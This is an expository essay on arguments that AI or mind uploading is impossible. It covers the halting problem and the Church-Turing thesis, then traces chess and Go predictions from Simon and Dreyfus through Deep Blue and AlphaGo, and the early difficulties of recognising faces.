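# Can artificial intelligence and mind uploading be ruled out as impossible?

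## What it means to rule out a machine

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do what people do with their minds, such as holding a conversation, proving a theorem or finding the way across a city. Mind uploading, a more speculative idea, means copying the workings of a person's brain into a computer closely enough that the person's mind continues there. Many people have declared one or the other impossible. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, written when electronic computers were only a few years old, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) answered critics who accepted that machines could do many things but insisted that they would never do some other thing.

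People have often been wrong to claim that machines would never do something. They said it about playing strong chess, recognising faces and driving in traffic, and machines now do all three. Similar claims have been made outside computing. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) quotes, without giving a source, a Boeing engineer who said of the 247, an airliner that held ten people, "There will never be a bigger plane built." But some machines really are impossible, such as an engine that runs for ever without fuel. A claim of impossibility is only as strong as the grounds for it, and people who call a machine impossible may have any of four quite different grounds in mind.

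### Four things that "impossible" can mean

Logic rules out some machines. Some programs never stop, such as one that searches for an odd number divisible by two. Programmers would like a checker that could correctly determine whether any given program will stop. Logicians call this the halting problem, and no program can solve it. Strachey (1965) gave the proof in a few lines in a letter to a computing journal. If such a checker, T, existed, someone could write a program P that first runs T on P itself. If T reports that P will stop, P goes into an endless loop. If T reports that P will run forever, P stops. Either way T is wrong about P, so no checker can be right about every program.

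Strachey had heard a proof that the halting problem is undecidable from Turing in 1953, but promptly forgot the details. Textbooks usually credit the result to Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that neither the problem nor this proof appears there. Turing did prove that no program can decide whether another will ever print a given symbol, and that problem translates easily into the halting problem. Stephen Kleene published the familiar argument in 1952, and Martin Davis used the name "halting problem" in print in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit. The proof itself is not in doubt, and Boyer and Moore (1982), in *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, guided a computer program through a version of it.

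A theorem like this rules out only what it mentions. Strachey's argument doesn't rule out a checker that is right about nearly all the programs people actually write, and software tools have already proved that certain Windows device-driver routines always finish. Armstrong and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which Bruce Edmonds argued from a mathematical result that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. That conclusion still allows for an algorithm that beats every human being in every situation a human being will ever meet.

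Physical law rules out other machines. The law of conservation of energy implies that no perpetual-motion machine will ever work, so someone who accepts the law can reject a blueprint for one without finding the specific flaw. This kind of argument rests on evidence about nature, whereas Strachey's needed only the supposition that T exists. The two are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) describes an imaginary computer that performs each step in half the time of the step before, and so completes infinitely many steps in a finite time. Such a machine could settle whether any ordinary program halts by running all of the program's steps, even if there are infinitely many, and checking whether it stopped. The idea contains no contradiction, so if nobody can build one, the reason is physics. Barriers of logic, mathematics and physical law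 are all *in-principle limits*, which no amount of money or effort can remove.

An *engineering impossibility* is weaker. The machine is conceivable, but no achievable means would ever produce it. In a 1952 discussion, which Jack Copeland quotes in his introduction to Turing's paper, the mathematician Max Newman said that a routine to make the Manchester computer analyse chess completely and find the best move would take only an hour or two to write, if nobody minded its running for "thousands of millions of years". Turing replied that all the real technical difficulty would lie in the time factor. Computer scientists call a problem *intractable* when it can be solved in principle but the time needed grows too fast with the size of the problem for the solution to be useful. On a real computer, even the halting problem can be solved in principle by waiting, because the memory is finite. Left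 to itself, the machine must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state, after which it will repeat itself forever. But the wait could be impractically long, because a memory of a million on-off switches has 2 to the power 1,000,000 states, a number about 300,000 digits long.

It is hard to show that something is impossible to engineer, because the claim must hold for every method anyone will ever devise. We know of no calculation behind the remark about the Boeing 247. Newman did have a calculation, and the gap he pointed to was enormous, but it applied to only one way of playing chess. A program that looks at a small part of the possible games may still play well.

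People sometimes mistake a true claim about one method for a claim about all machines. Turing considered the argument that people cannot be machines because no set of rules could tell them what to do in every situation. Drivers can be told to stop at red and go at green, for example, but a fault might light both together. Stopping may be safest, but it could cause difficulty later. Turing agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every eventuality, but denied that this shows people are not machines. A rule of conduct is an instruction that someone can consciously obey, whereas a law of behaviour is a regularity of nature, such as that a man squeaks if you pinch him. Something may run entirely by laws of behaviour without containing a rulebook. The failure of rulebooks therefore counts against building a mind out of rulebooks, but not against other methods.

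### Doing something and understanding it

A second distinction, which applies to all of these claims, is between performance and understanding. A *performance claim* is about what a machine will or will not do, and observation can test it. A *claim about understanding* is about whether a machine that performs a task means, understands or experiences anything. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson combined the two in a 1949 lecture that Turing quotes. Jefferson would not agree that machine equals brain until a machine wrote a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt, and not by the chance fall of symbols". Even excellent sonnets would not show that a computer had met this demand, because they would not show that it had felt anything.

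Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with an imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. He answered Jefferson by imagining an oral examination in which a machine defends the wording of its sonnet, explaining that "a winter's day" would scan but that nobody wants to be compared to one. Teachers use such examinations to find out whether a pupil understands something or has learnt it by rote. To be consistent, anyone who refuses this evidence from a machine, and asks to feel its thoughts from the inside, should also doubt that other people have minds.

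This is a good reply to someone who thinks performance is no evidence of understanding, but it does not make the two the same. According to Copeland's introduction to Turing's paper, Turing never said that it did; he offered a criterion for thinking and disclaimed any intention of defining it. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy showed in 1956 why the difference matters. A computer that stored a suitable reply to every conversation that could take place in the time allowed would pass the test by looking things up, and hardly anyone would say that it was thinking. Copeland answers that the table would be astronomically large, so no such machine bears on what passing the test would show in the actual world. That seems right, but the example still shows that performance and understanding are different ideas, and John Searle's Chinese Room argument of 1980 relies on the same distinction. Turing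 did not deny that there was a mystery about consciousness, but he thought that one could settle what machines can do without solving that mystery.

### Algorithms, and one machine for all of them

An algorithm is a procedure so exact that following it takes no thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, logicians mean a finite list of exact instructions that, if carried out without error, yields the result in a finite number of steps. A person must also be able, in principle, to follow the instructions with only pencil and paper, using no insight or ingenuity. Long multiplication is an example. In the 1930s, a "computer" was a person employed to do this kind of work.

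Turing's 1936 paper described an idealised version of such a person, a device that reads and writes symbols on a paper tape, one square at a time, and is always in one of a finite number of internal states. Logicians now call it a Turing machine. Turing discovered that one such machine can do the work of any other by keeping a description of the other machine on its own tape and following it. *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* reproduces the sentence in which he announced "a single machine which can be used to compute any computable sequence".

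In 1950 Turing used a simple example to explain how a computer can imitate another machine. A wheel clicks round between three positions, a lever can hold it still, and a lamp lights in one of the positions. A small table can list the wheel's next position for every combination of wheel and lever positions. A computer that stores the table and looks up each step will behave just as the wheel does. The Manchester computer had about 2 to the power 165,000 possible states, but a larger computer could imitate it in the same way. So, apart from questions of speed and storage, a new job requires only a new program. In theory, the machine's material doesn't matter either. Charles Babbage designed his nineteenth-century Analytical Engine to be entirely mechanical, and Turing concluded that the use of electricity in both brains and modern computers is a superficial similarity.

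Because computers are universal, the claim that a computer will never do something has to cover every program that anyone could write, not just the programs written so far.

Something is *computable* if a general-purpose computer can work it out by some step-by-step procedure. The Church-Turing thesis, which Alonzo Church and Turing proposed independently in the mid-1930s, is the claim that a Turing machine can carry out any algorithm that a person could follow with pencil and paper. The main evidence is that Church, Turing and others analysed the notion of an algorithm in very different ways and all arrived at the same class of functions. Turing did not think the thesis could be proved mathematically, because he regarded every argument for it as ultimately an appeal to intuition. Kleene's reason was that the everyday idea of a mechanical procedure is too vague to prove a theorem about.

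People often draw from the thesis the conclusion that a computer can simulate a brain. Searle drew it, though he is a leading critic of machine understanding, and called it trivial. It does not follow: the thesis concerns what a clerk can do by rote, and a brain may or may not work like a clerk. The slip is so easy that a philosopher who had written an encyclopedia entry on AI found it in the printed text, to the author's own astonishment, and wrote about it in *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*

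Reaching a conclusion about brains requires a different premise, one about physics, that a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any desired accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as an open question. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards described a wave that starts from computable conditions but develops in a way no Turing machine can compute, although nobody knows whether those starting conditions can occur in nature. For many purposes, though, exact simulation is unnecessary. Nerve cells vary continuously while digital computers move in discrete steps, and Turing granted that this makes them different machines. He used the example of an analogue calculator that gives slightly inexact answers. A digital computer could not predict exactly what the calculator would print when asked for π, but it could choose at random among values from 3.12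 to 3.16, with suitable probabilities, and an interrogator would struggle to tell the two machines apart.

### Writing the rules and learning them

Until the 1980s most AI researchers worked on what is now called *symbolic AI*, in which programmers wrote explicit rules for manipulating symbols. The problem with the traffic lights applies to this style in particular. So does Ada Lovelace's remark that Babbage's engine could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform". People recognise a friend's face without knowing how they do it, so they cannot very well order a machine to do the same.

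Turing also estimated the work needed to write a program for the imitation game. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that sixty people working at his pace for fifty years might finish it if they threw nothing away. He thought it better to write a simple program resembling a child's mind and then educate it.

*Machine learning* is the modern form of that idea. The programmer writes a program that contains many adjustable numbers, often starting at random values. To teach it to sort photographs, for example, people show it a picture and compare its answer with the right one. A fixed procedure then shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After this has been repeated with enough pictures, the program sorts well, often even with pictures that weren't used to train it. People wrote the procedure for adjusting the numbers, but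 nobody wrote the program's rule for telling a cat from a dog, and it may be very hard to extract that rule from the finished program. Turing also expected this. He wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what went on inside it.

A *neural network* is a program of this kind whose numbers set the strength of the connections between many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. A *language model* is a neural network trained to estimate what comes next in a passage of text. Its makers usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. It still runs on an ordinary computer, so the halting theorem applies to it as much as to any other program. An argument that nobody could ever write down the rules for some skill does not apply to a language model, because its makers do not have to write down those rules.

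### "You will never be able to make one to do X"

Under the heading "Arguments from Various Disabilities", Turing collected the most common claims of his day about what machines could never do. Critics said a machine could never be kind or friendly, have a sense of humour, tell right from wrong, make mistakes, fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream, make someone fall in love with it, learn from experience, use words properly, or do anything really new. They seldom offered any support for these claims.

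Turing thought that people who said what machines could never do were generalising from experience without noticing it. Someone who has seen thousands of machines, all ugly and each useless for anything but the narrow purpose it was built for, concludes that machines are like that by nature. Turing compared this to the way English children decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. In both cases the sample is large but unrepresentative. He added that many of the limitations were associated with the very small storage of the machines people knew. Saying that a machine cannot vary its behaviour much just meant that it cannot store much, and until shortly before he wrote, a store of even a thousand digits had been very rare.

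Other items on the list fail on inspection. One is the claim that machines cannot make mistakes. This is true in the sense that an abstract machine, by definition, never departs from its rules, but a machine that draws general conclusions from limited evidence will sometimes draw false ones while following its rules. Turing also suspected that many of the claims were really about consciousness. When he described a method by which a machine might do one of these things, his listeners were unimpressed because they felt that any such method, being mechanical, was rather base. The list does mix claims about performance, such as whether a machine can make someone fall in love with it, with claims that are at least partly about what, if anything, a machine feels, such as whether it can fall in love.

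The diagnosis explains why people believed these things on poor grounds, but a claim with poor grounds may still be true. Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his own view. The diagnosis also does not apply to an objection that starts from a theorem instead of from experience. Turing dealt separately with one such objection, which critics built on the work of the logician Kurt Gödel.

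### Human-level AI and mind uploading

The larger impossibility arguments are mainly about two machines. One is human-level AI, or *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a system that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Armstrong and colleagues note that "AI" alone used to mean this. The definition covers only performance, so a system could meet it whether or not it understood anything.

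The other is mind uploading, and defining it requires distinguishing two ways of copying a system. A *simulation* matches the system's outputs. An *emulation* matches them by reproducing the system's inner causal dynamics at some chosen level of detail. A programmer who rewrites an old video game so that it looks and plays the same has simulated the game. A programmer who reproduces the workings of the old console's processor, so that the original game runs unaltered, has emulated the console. A *whole-brain emulation* would emulate nearly all the neurons of a particular brain, or of a kind of brain such as a mouse's. *Mind uploading* is whole-brain emulation of a particular person, plus the claim that this reproduces or continues the person's mind. Someone can accept that engineers might one day build the emulation and still reject that claim.

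## Chess: what was predicted and what the programs did

Chess attracted the early builders of AI because its rules are few and exact, and because people regard skill at it as a mark of intelligence. In 1949 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described how a computer might play. According to the Computer History Museum's *Opening Moves*, he thought the problem had no practical importance but hoped it would "act as a wedge" in attacking more significant ones. Over the next fifty years people confidently predicted both success and failure for chess programs, and some of the predictions that sound alike make quite different claims.

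### The predictions

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, made the best-known forecast in an after-dinner address to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. He had prepared the address with his colleague Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Simon predicted that within ten years "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it from competing. He also predicted that in the same ten years a computer would prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

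The chess forecast was a claim about performance with a deadline, so anyone could check it, and it failed in 1967. Some people had never believed it. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* page quotes a player who had read about the program behind the forecast and laughed, because "I knew too much about chess". Simon never recanted, and in a 1998 email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he told the computer scientist William Rapaport that he considered the four predictions highly successful and would make them again in the same position.

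Mortimer Taube, a pioneer of document indexing, wrote in 1960 that machines "cannot play chess any more than they can play football". A person sees at a glance that the squares between two pieces are empty, whereas a computer has to calculate it, and Taube held that calculating is not the same as seeing. He thought much of the enjoyment of chess comes from seeing such relationships. In his sense of the word, a program that beat every human being alive would still not be playing, so no result on the board could refute him, including the machines' later victories. His definition does seem too strict, though, because someone blind from birth can learn chess, and nobody would say that this person isn't really playing.

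Chess masters disagreed about whether computers would ever beat them. Winter's *Chess and Computers* collects many of their remarks. On Moscow television in 1963, the grandmaster Yuri Averbakh expected machines that could compete with grandmasters in about 35 years. The former world champion Vasily Smyslov replied that a machine could no more outplay a man than a mechanical composer could rival human fantasy. In 2004 Smyslov went through one of his own best games with a computer, found mistake after mistake, and conceded that the computer could now outdo anyone. The American writers Horowitz and Rothenberg expected in 1963 that human beings would keep the championship "for centuries to come" unless "a fantastic superspeed electronic brain" appeared. Bobby Fischer thought in 1968 that a computer would eventually become champion, since it couldn't be as hard as putting a man on the moon. Garry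 Kasparov, then world champion, told a French magazine in 1989, "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!"

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter speculated that there might be programs that could beat anyone at chess, but that "they will not be exclusively chess players". They would be generally intelligent and as temperamental as people, and one of them might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather discuss poetry. He expected this because he thought that play at the highest level draws on the whole of intelligence.

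### How a program searches

Most chess programs have worked by looking ahead. Suppose it is White's turn, with 35 legal moves available, a typical number in the middle of a game. The program tries each move in its memory, then each of Black's replies, then each of White's answers to those replies. Programmers call these branching moves a *game tree*, and one turn by one player a half-move. The program can rarely reach the end of the game, so it stops at some depth and scores the positions there. A simple scoring rule, or *evaluation function*, counts a pawn as one point, a knight or bishop as three, a rook as five and a queen as nine, and adds a little for pieces with room to move.

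The program then works backwards from those scores. Where Black is to move, it carries back the score that is worst for White, since a good opponent will choose the move that leads to it, and where White is to move, it carries back the best score. When the scores reach the top of the tree, the program plays the move with the highest score.

The tree of possible moves quickly becomes too large to search in full. With about 35 legal moves in each position, two half-moves give 35 × 35, or 1,225, positions, and four give about 1.5 million. Eight half-moves, which is four turns for each player, give 35 to the power 8, or about 2.25 trillion. A computer that scored a million positions a second would need about 26 days to choose one move.

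A method called *alpha-beta pruning* removes much of this work without changing the answer. Suppose the program has found that one of White's moves leads to an even game at worst. It then considers a second move, and the first reply it examines wins White's queen for nothing. The program can reject the second move without examining Black's other replies, because the move is already worse than the first and a stronger reply would only make it worse still.

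The saving is greatest when the program examines the strongest moves first. To prove that White can get at least a certain score, it then needs to consider only one move for White each turn, but all of Black's replies. Over eight half-moves, this gives 35⁴ final positions. To prove that White can get no more than that score, the program considers all of White's moves but only one reply by Black to each, which gives another 35⁴. The two sets share one position, so the total is 2 × 35⁴ − 1, or about 3 million instead of 2.25 trillion. In practice programs save less, because they have to estimate which moves are strongest. The tree still grows exponentially, but in the best case a program can look about twice as far ahead with the same amount of computation.

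Many early programs also used a riskier shortcut, in which a separate routine picked out a few "plausible" moves and the program ignored the rest, even if they included the best move. Searching to a fixed depth can also cause errors, because the program may score a position before an exchange of pieces has finished. Dr. Dobb's calls this the *horizon effect*. If the last half-move the program examines is a queen taking a pawn, it counts a pawn gained and never reaches the reply that captures the queen. Programmers reduce the problem by following captures to their end before scoring.

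### Dreyfus on what programs lack

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave the most detailed argument that progress with digital computers would stall. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), written for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, began by reviewing existing chess programs. In 1956 a program at Los Alamos had beaten a weak player on a six-by-six board. A later program by Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw had lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960, and had not improved since. Dreyfus wrote that the only advance in nine years seemed to be that a machine now played poorly on a full-sized board. He judged that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", with two years left in Simon's ten-year forecast.

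He thought the programs had stalled because people process information in three ways that the programs lacked.

Dreyfus called one of them *fringe consciousness*. Simon had recorded a chess player thinking aloud, who first noticed that an enemy rook was undefended and then worked out what would follow from pushing a pawn. Dreyfus agreed that computers could do the second step, which he called "counting out", but argued that the first, "zeroing in", was a different process. Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that a player considers fewer than 100 positions in choosing a move, too few to check every piece and all its possible defenders. Dreyfus suggested that cues from all over the board stay at the edge of the player's awareness and make one area look promising, without the player considering them one by one.

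An opponent might reply that the player had searched the board unconsciously. Dreyfus asked why, if that search is fast and accurate, it doesn't continue until it finds the best move. If the search is not fast and accurate, he asked what the player gains by switching to a slow, conscious version of it. His argument overlooks the possibility that the unconscious search is quick but rough, good enough to pick out three moves worth examining but too unreliable to choose among them.

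Another human ability, according to Dreyfus, is *telling the essential from the accidental*. Newell, Shaw and Simon had written a program that planned its solutions to logic puzzles by first ignoring minor changes. But they had classified eight of its twelve operations as essential and four as inessential before it ran, so the insight came from them. A second program written to do the classifying would raise the same problem, because it too would need a way to tell what was essential.

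The last is *tolerance of ambiguity*. "Stand near me" may mean a few inches to a child in a crowd and a mile to a colleague at a weapons laboratory. The phrase is exact enough in each case, without a definition of "near" that fits all occasions. Dreyfus found the same thing in the idea of danger in chess. Whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is ahead and who has the initiative, and some of those things depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. A program that uses a short definition of danger will play crudely, and one that tries to include everything will, he argued, loop forever without making a move.

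Dreyfus then divided intelligent activity into four areas. He thought digital computers suited to two of them.

| Area | Some of his examples | Prospects for digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| I. Associationistic | Learning nonsense syllables; word-by-word translation | Good |
| II. Non-formal | Using ordinary language; riddles; ill-defined problems | None |
| III. Simple formal | Noughts and crosses; draughts; proofs in simple logic | Good |
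| IV. Complex formal | Chess; Go; proofs in harder mathematics | Slight |

He concluded that significant progress in Areas II and IV "must await computers of an entirely different sort", and that the only existing example was the human brain.

That sentence goes well beyond Dreyfus's report on the programs of 1965, and his argument for it is less settled than it sounds. He called the difficulty of searching a finite game like chess "only a practical objection", since a machine could in principle calculate every line to the end. A few pages later he claimed that the limit would become one of principle once programmers refined their evaluations far enough, because the definition of danger was circular. He also admitted that nobody could fix a limit to what clever shortcuts might achieve, and that only experiment would show how far faster machines could go. He granted that a digital computer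 could in principle simulate the brain, although nobody knew the equations and solving them would take far too long.

So his case against chess programs was mostly a claim of engineering impossibility, supported mainly by the recent lack of progress. The argument from the circle, which would have made this a limit in principle, fails because a program doesn't need a complete definition of danger. It can play out the captures in memory and check whether it loses the piece, or it can use a rough measure and correct it by looking further ahead.

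Readers took away the strong version of Dreyfus's claim about chess. Afflictor's *No Computer Developed In The Intervening Years* reproduces a June 1966 *New Yorker* item that presented the argument about chess and fringe consciousness to a general audience. Gardner (1972), in *Can Computers Ever Learn How to Be People?*, reported that Dreyfus was convinced no digital computer would ever play grandmaster chess. Dreyfus had also proposed, more modestly, that a person who zeroed in on the interesting part of the board and then had a machine do the counting out would make a formidable opponent.

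### Mac Hack and Papert's reply

In 1967 Dreyfus lost a chess game to Mac Hack, a program that Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT. Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on AI there, had arranged the game. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) reports that a computing newsletter reprinted the moves with no comment except Dreyfus's phrase about amateur chess. Dreyfus protested that the newsletter had misquoted him, because he had been describing existing programs and had not made a prediction.

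Dreyfus was right about that sentence, because it was in the present tense and Mac Hack was new. His loss of one game to it also did not show that a digital computer could play like a master, and Gardner noted five years later that Mac Hack still did not. But Dreyfus had used the weakness of the existing programs as evidence that the boundary "is near", and a stronger program had appeared within two years. Winter reprints a game in which Mac Hack checkmated another human player in 21 moves. Fischer annotated that game for a boys' magazine and called Black's play "a disgrace to the human race".

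Papert's memo is long and angry, and much of it is about Dreyfus's competence. Its best argument is about the distinction between draughts and chess. Arthur Samuel's draughts program had beaten a former Connecticut champion, so Dreyfus had to explain why success at draughts did not mean that programs would succeed at chess. He wrote that a draughts program could explore all possibilities to a depth of as many as twenty moves. Papert calculated that even with only five legal moves at each turn, twenty turns give more than 32 trillion sequences. The true average for draughts is nearer seven, and with seven, a machine that examined a million sequences a second would take about 2,500 years. Samuel's program therefore could not have been calculating everything. It played well with a limited search and an imperfect evaluation, as a chess program must, so Dreyfus was wrong to treat a difference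 of degree between the two games as a difference of kind.

Papert also objected that when a particular method failed, or Newell and Simon reported a technical problem, Dreyfus took it as an obstacle for any digital computer. Dreyfus never asked whether a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do better. His evidence was also old, mostly from an anthology of the earliest work. Some of those programs had played so few games that Papert thought they were almost certainly full of programming errors.

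Dreyfus had argued that a program that discards some moves will sometimes miss a winning combination that a person could find, so there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot. Papert pointed out that people miss winning moves too. If missing them shows that machines lack intelligence, then every human player lacks it as well. The argument may still show that machines will be fallible, but a fallible machine can play good chess.

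Papert proposed four kinds of obstacle to building a robot of modest intelligence. "Turing barriers" are absolute limits on what any finite machine can do. "Theory barriers" are gaps in current knowledge. "Economic barriers" are shortages of money and computing capacity, and "people barriers" are shortages of skilled programmers. He thought the obstacles Dreyfus took for a Turing barrier were mostly economic and people barriers. This was a good diagnosis for chess, although Papert had shown only that Dreyfus's reasons did not rule out a program of grandmaster strength, not that one was possible.

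### From Levy's bet to Deep Blue

In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess champion, bet the AI researcher John McCarthy £500 that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. Papert and several others later joined McCarthy's side. Levy's forecast covered only those ten years. In August 1978 he played Chess 4.7, a program from Northwestern University, in Toronto. He won by 3½ points to 1½ and collected his money. In 1989 he lost all four games to a later machine, Deep Thought.

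The Northwestern programmers had given up trying to select plausible moves. Their program examined every legal move to a fixed depth, used alpha-beta pruning, and relied on faster hardware to search deeper. Dreyfus had remarked in a footnote that programs without clever shortcuts had so far done as well as those with them, or better. He took this as a sign that the shortcuts were failing, but he did not expect the simpler method to bring a program to master level.

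Dr. Dobb's lists Cray Blitz, which ran on a supercomputer, as the strongest chess program of 1983. HiTech followed in 1985, built by a team at Carnegie Mellon University that included Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion. Deep Thought was also built at Carnegie Mellon, and its developers moved to IBM, where they developed Deep Blue. In February 1996 Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov but lost the match. In May 1997, in New York, it beat him 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match.

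Deep Blue had hundreds of chips designed for chess and could examine about 200 million positions a second. At that speed, searching every line eight half-moves deep would take a little over three hours, or about 0.015 seconds in the best case with alpha-beta pruning. The machine normally searched much deeper than that, and followed forcing lines further still. Its designers tuned the several thousand adjustable parts of its evaluation function with the help of grandmasters, and gave it a library of opening moves. It therefore had far more chess knowledge than the early programs, but people had supplied most of it.

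Simon's forecast came true about thirty years late, if a match victory over the champion counts as winning the championship. Kasparov's prediction of "never" proved wrong after eight years. Horowitz and Rothenberg had hedged their prediction with an exception for superfast computers, and that exception turned out to apply.

Hofstadter's speculation was the least accurate, because Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess. When it won the opening game in 1996, he changed his mind about chess: "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He added that a machine could bypass deep thinking, just as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. In 2007 he said he would not have predicted that the champion would lose to "a rather boring kind of chess program architecture". His change of mind was partly justified, although it may look like moving the goalposts,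 because he had believed that the only route to unbeatable chess ran through general intelligence and then learned from Deep Blue that there was another. In The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue*, the logician Selmer Bringsjord similarly points out that chess can in theory be reduced to mathematical operations, and he denies that computers which beat grandmasters will ever match their makers in intellect.

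The result was a clear defeat for Dreyfus on chess. A digital computer had reached the top of the game by counting out alternatives, without a human partner to zero in on the promising ones. But Dreyfus had said that people do not play this way, so the computer's success was not evidence that he had misdescribed human players.

### Go and learned evaluation

Dreyfus had put Go next to chess in Area IV, as a game that needs "global intuition" as well as detailed calculation. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround territory. A typical position has about 250 legal moves. Looking eight half-moves ahead therefore means considering around 15 billion billion positions, and even in the best case alpha-beta pruning leaves nearly 8 billion.

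Scoring positions is the harder problem in Go. Counting the pieces in chess gives a fair first estimate of who is winning, but counting the stones in the middle of a Go game is little help. Strong players often call a shape good or bad without being able to give a rule for it. Programmers spent decades trying to write such rules, and their programs stayed weak. Programs improved after 2006, when they began to judge a position by playing out large numbers of partly random games from it, but they still did not reach the level of the best professionals.

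AlphaGo, built by the company DeepMind, used machine learning to fill the gap. One neural network learned to predict the moves of strong human players by training on about 30 million positions from their games, then improved by playing against versions of itself. A second network learned to estimate who would win by training on millions of positions from those self-played games. During a game, the first network picked out a few moves to explore and the second evaluated the positions they led to. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. Its developers reported that in an earlier match, against the European champion Fan Hui, it had evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

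This looks much like zeroing in followed by counting out. The first network reduces some 250 legal moves to a handful, largely without working through the consequences of each. Its programmers hand-coded some facts about the position, such as how many stones a move would capture, but not how to weigh those facts or which larger patterns to look for. In 1965 Simon was confident that researchers could question chess masters, discover their rules of thumb and build them into a program. Dreyfus thought that the masters had no such rules to give. In Go, hand-written evaluation failed and a method that needs no rules from experts succeeded, and both results are evidence for his view. Dreyfus had also quoted with approval Shannon's hope for a computer that would work naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities".

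But Shannon and Dreyfus expected this to require a new kind of machine, whereas AlphaGo ran on ordinary digital processors. Each of its networks takes in the whole board as a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them in a fixed order, and produces more numbers. Every step is discrete and exact, and Dreyfus had maintained that a process made of such steps could not do the work of fringe consciousness. AlphaGo may have nothing like fringe consciousness, which is a question about understanding or experience, but it does the job that Dreyfus thought required it. His dilemma about unconscious search also left out the possibility that a quick, rough process proposes a few moves and a slower one checks them, and AlphaGo's design fits that description.

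Dreyfus's argument is weakest on learning. He had foreseen the suggestion that a machine might learn what it could not be told, and had rejected it. He wrote that learning from experience requires the ability to tell the essential from the accidental, so a machine without that ability could not learn it. Shannon had also noticed that the programs he knew did not learn from their mistakes, and in Scientific American in February 1950 he called this the chief weakness of a chess machine. AlphaGo is only a partial counterexample to Dreyfus, because its programmers had chosen some of the features its networks considered, although the networks learned how much each one mattered. In 2017 a successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned which features of a position mattered without that help or any human games. It started with only the rules and the positions of the stones, and played only against itself. Within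 months a version of the same system, AlphaZero, had also learned chess, and it beat a leading conventional program while examining far fewer positions.

Learned evaluation supports Dreyfus's criticism of hand-written rules, but only for Go. He was wrong about that method in chess, since Deep Blue won with an evaluation that people had largely written. He was also wrong about what digital computers could do in both games.

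Chess and Go don't test what Dreyfus said about Area II, because their rules settle completely what can matter, and a program can generate as many practice games as its owners will pay for. Dreyfus contrasted such games with betting on horses. A gambler usually considers a horse's age, its jockey and its past results, but on some days the deciding fact is that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. Nobody can list all such facts in advance. Papert answered that human gamblers overlook them too, and that a machine need only do as well as people do. That standard is reasonable, but only tasks outside board games can show whether a machine can meet it.

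## Recognising faces

A chess program receives the position as a short, exact list of pieces and squares, but a face-recognition program receives a photograph, and nobody can give it a set of rules for deciding which parts matter.

Many writers have said that recognising faces would be hard for a machine, but no well-known author seems to have said flatly that it would be impossible. Dreyfus and the physicist Satosi Watanabe came closest, but both were writing about patterns in general.

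### Two claims about patterns

Dreyfus sorted pattern recognition into the same four areas as games. He thought a digital computer could read a typed page, because each letter always has the same shape. He put varied and distorted patterns in Area II, which he called "totally intractable" for digital computers, meaning hopeless and not merely slow to compute. He named the human face and artistic style as especially demanding cases. As with chess, he left open the possibility that some other kind of machine might recognise such patterns.

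Programs of the time checked a pattern against a list of traits, and Dreyfus argued that no such list would work for faces. Many faces are alike, so the list would have to be long, and searching it would soon become unmanageable. Some traits also can't be separated from the rest of the face. A person's eyes may be unrecognisable through a slit, because their character depends on the nose and mouth around them. And the members of a group may have no single trait in common. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein had pointed out that relatives resemble one another through overlapping similarities, such as build or gait. Dreyfus thought people handle such cases by comparison with a typical example, such as a typical Cézanne when they recognise an unfamiliar painting as his. By contrast, he thought a digital computer was in the same position as brain-injured patients who could identify a triangle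 only by counting its sides, and who could not cope with everyday life.

The programs of 1965 partly supported Dreyfus. Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser, who worked on the problem, admitted that programs got their useful features from human programmers and that they could "barely guess" how to change this. Dreyfus knew of one program that generated its own features, and he granted that it made the problem partly soluble, but it recognised only five letters. One optimist had promised in 1957 that a device would read a whole page at a glance within about two years, but in 1963 no versatile print reader was in sight.

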